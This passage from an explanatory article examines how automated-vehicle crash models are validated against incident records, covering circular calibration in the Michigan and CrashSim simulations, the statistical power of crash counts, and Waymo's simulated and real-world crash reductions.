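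The result depends on what counts as unusual. Counting rain, which was present in 11% of the crashes, lowers the share in unremarkable conditions to between 82% and 89%, depending on how much the categories overlap. Of the 2,100 crashes in the sample, 1,001 involved driver assistance, so the figure does not describe driverless cars alone.

By the same definition, at least 79% of human drivers' crashes were unremarkable. The difference from automated vehicles comes from inattention and poor driving, which account for 19.8% of human crashes but are categories designed for people. A neural network's failure to notice a lorry is unlikely to be recorded as inattention. Unusual road conditions were present in about 5% of the automated vehicles' crashes, compared with 1.3% of human crashes.

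Conditions that account for a small share of crashes can still be dangerous. If roadworks and earlier incidents affect 1% of driving but 5% of crashes, a mile in those conditions is about five times as dangerous as an ordinary mile. The reports don't include mileage, so nobody can calculate this risk from them.

The coded fields may also omit what made a crash unusual. The Cruise crash was recorded as happening on an ordinary city street, but the order of events was rare. The finding therefore does not show that rare combinations of events matter little. It does support Liu and colleagues' case for testing basic skills, though their own results for Autoware support that case more directly.

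### When the comparison is circular

Validating a model against incident records is circular if engineers used the same facts from those records to build or adjust it. For example, if records show that 60% of crashes are rear-end crashes, an engineer might adjust the simulated drivers until 60% of their crashes are too. Comparing the two percentages later will show only whether the adjustment worked. It won't show whether the simulated crashes have the right causes, because drivers who fall asleep and drivers who look at their phones could both be adjusted to produce the same percentage.

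The Michigan driving environment's close match to the recorded frequencies of crash types is circular, because its human errors were calibrated to match those same frequencies. The match in the overall crash rate may be circular too. If the calibration targets were crashes per mile for each type, matching them all would also fix the total.

Even an independent match would be hard to interpret, because the recorded rate is an average for all of Michigan, including motorways and country roads. The simulation covers a small network of city streets and roundabouts, and there is no reason to expect the correct rate for those streets to equal the state average.

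Comparing where crashes happen, for example at intersections or roundabouts, is a more independent check. If the calibration used only crash types, it did not directly force the locations to match, though the two are related because angle crashes mostly happen where roads cross. Impact speeds would be a better test, because the calibration does not adjust them and they determine how badly people are hurt.

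The match in CrashSim's crash-type shares is also circular, because its instructions included the real ones. Its other comparisons vary.

| Comparison in CrashSim | Is it independent? |
|---|---|
| Timing of the stages before impact | No. The program pushes each run towards the timing of a recorded crash |
| Braking before impact | No. The program also copies the recorded acceleration |
| Vehicles leaving the road | No. The program penalises it, and the comparison is with other generators |
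| Part of the car that is hit | Partly. It is not a direct target, but the copied motion influences it |

Peng and colleagues took both their library of recorded motion and the real behaviour used for comparison from SHRP 2. The timing and braking results could become informative if the researchers removed some crashes from the library and compared the generated crashes only with those. A good match would then show that behaviour from one set of crashes carries over to another.

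Crash shares usually change little from year to year, so a simulator calibrated on one year would match the next year's shares almost automatically. Holding back a year of records is therefore a weaker test than holding back a city with a different road layout, where the simulator has to predict how the mix of crashes changes with the roads.

### Comparing rates

Calculating a crash rate requires the distance driven as well as the number of crashes. NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far these drive, so engineers cannot tell from the federal files alone which company's cars crash most often per mile. They have to obtain mileage from the companies, some of which publish it.

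Checks against incident records also need enough crashes. Suppose a model predicts ten crashes for a fleet over the next year. Chance alone could produce anything from 4 to 17, so a count in that range is compatible with the prediction. If the true rate is twice the predicted one, the expected count is 20, but there is still a 30% chance of 17 or fewer crashes, in which case the model would pass the check. If the model predicted 40 crashes and the true rate were again twice as high, it would pass less than one time in 500. The comparison with five junctions in Leeds had too few crashes.

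The overall crash rate is also a weak test of whether a model can identify dangerous conditions. Engineers can learn more from the same crashes by checking how dangerous the model rated the conditions in which they happened. If 40 crashes occur and the model's ranking is no better than chance, about four should happen in the tenth of driving that it rates most dangerous. Sixteen would be strong evidence that the ranking works, even if the model's overall rate is wrong.

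### Predicting later accidents

The most convincing test is to fix the model, publish its predictions and compare them with the incidents that follow. Researchers rarely do this. The Leeds predictions, for example, came after the crashes they were compared with. Testing a model on old records that it never used is still worthwhile, but researchers who can see those records may unintentionally keep adjusting their method until its results match them.

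Developers may change the software several times while forecasters wait for enough accidents to accumulate, and a recall like Avride's removes the behaviour that a model may have predicted correctly. Reporting rules can also change. A forecast of minor crashes made in early 2025 would have been too high under the new federal threshold, however good the model was. Forecasters can reduce this problem by predicting events that are reportable under every set of rules, such as airbag deployments.

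Waymo's 2021 simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, are the closest thing driverless cars have to a check of a learned accident model against incident records. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. In nearly all the crashes that the software neither avoided nor made less severe, another vehicle hit the simulated Waymo car from behind.

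Waymo's cars have since driven far enough for a comparison with real outcomes. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

Both the simulations and the fleet record indicate that the software prevents most severe crashes, but their percentages measure different things. The simulations replayed fatal crashes from one city, while the fleet figures cover injuries in several cities and come from later software. The fleet's count also includes any new crashes that the software causes, which the simulations do not. That count is still far below the human benchmark, so any new crashes have not cancelled out the benefit.

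Waymo researchers carried out both studies. Outsiders can check the crash counts against the federal reports, but the size of the reduction also depends on the human benchmark, including how it adjusts for unreported crashes. That adjustment matters more for minor crashes than for severe ones, which people nearly always report.

The simulations also implied that the remaining crashes would be ones in which other drivers hit the car from behind. The crash in Atlanta was one of these, and the California reports contain many involving other companies' cars. The simulations therefore predicted the kind of accident correctly, but this was not difficult because rear-end crashes were already the most common type in the reports from 2014 to 2017. A harder test would be to predict which of the software's own mistakes will cause the next serious crash. Researchers could confirm such a prediction from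 the public records only if the company left the narrative uncensored.
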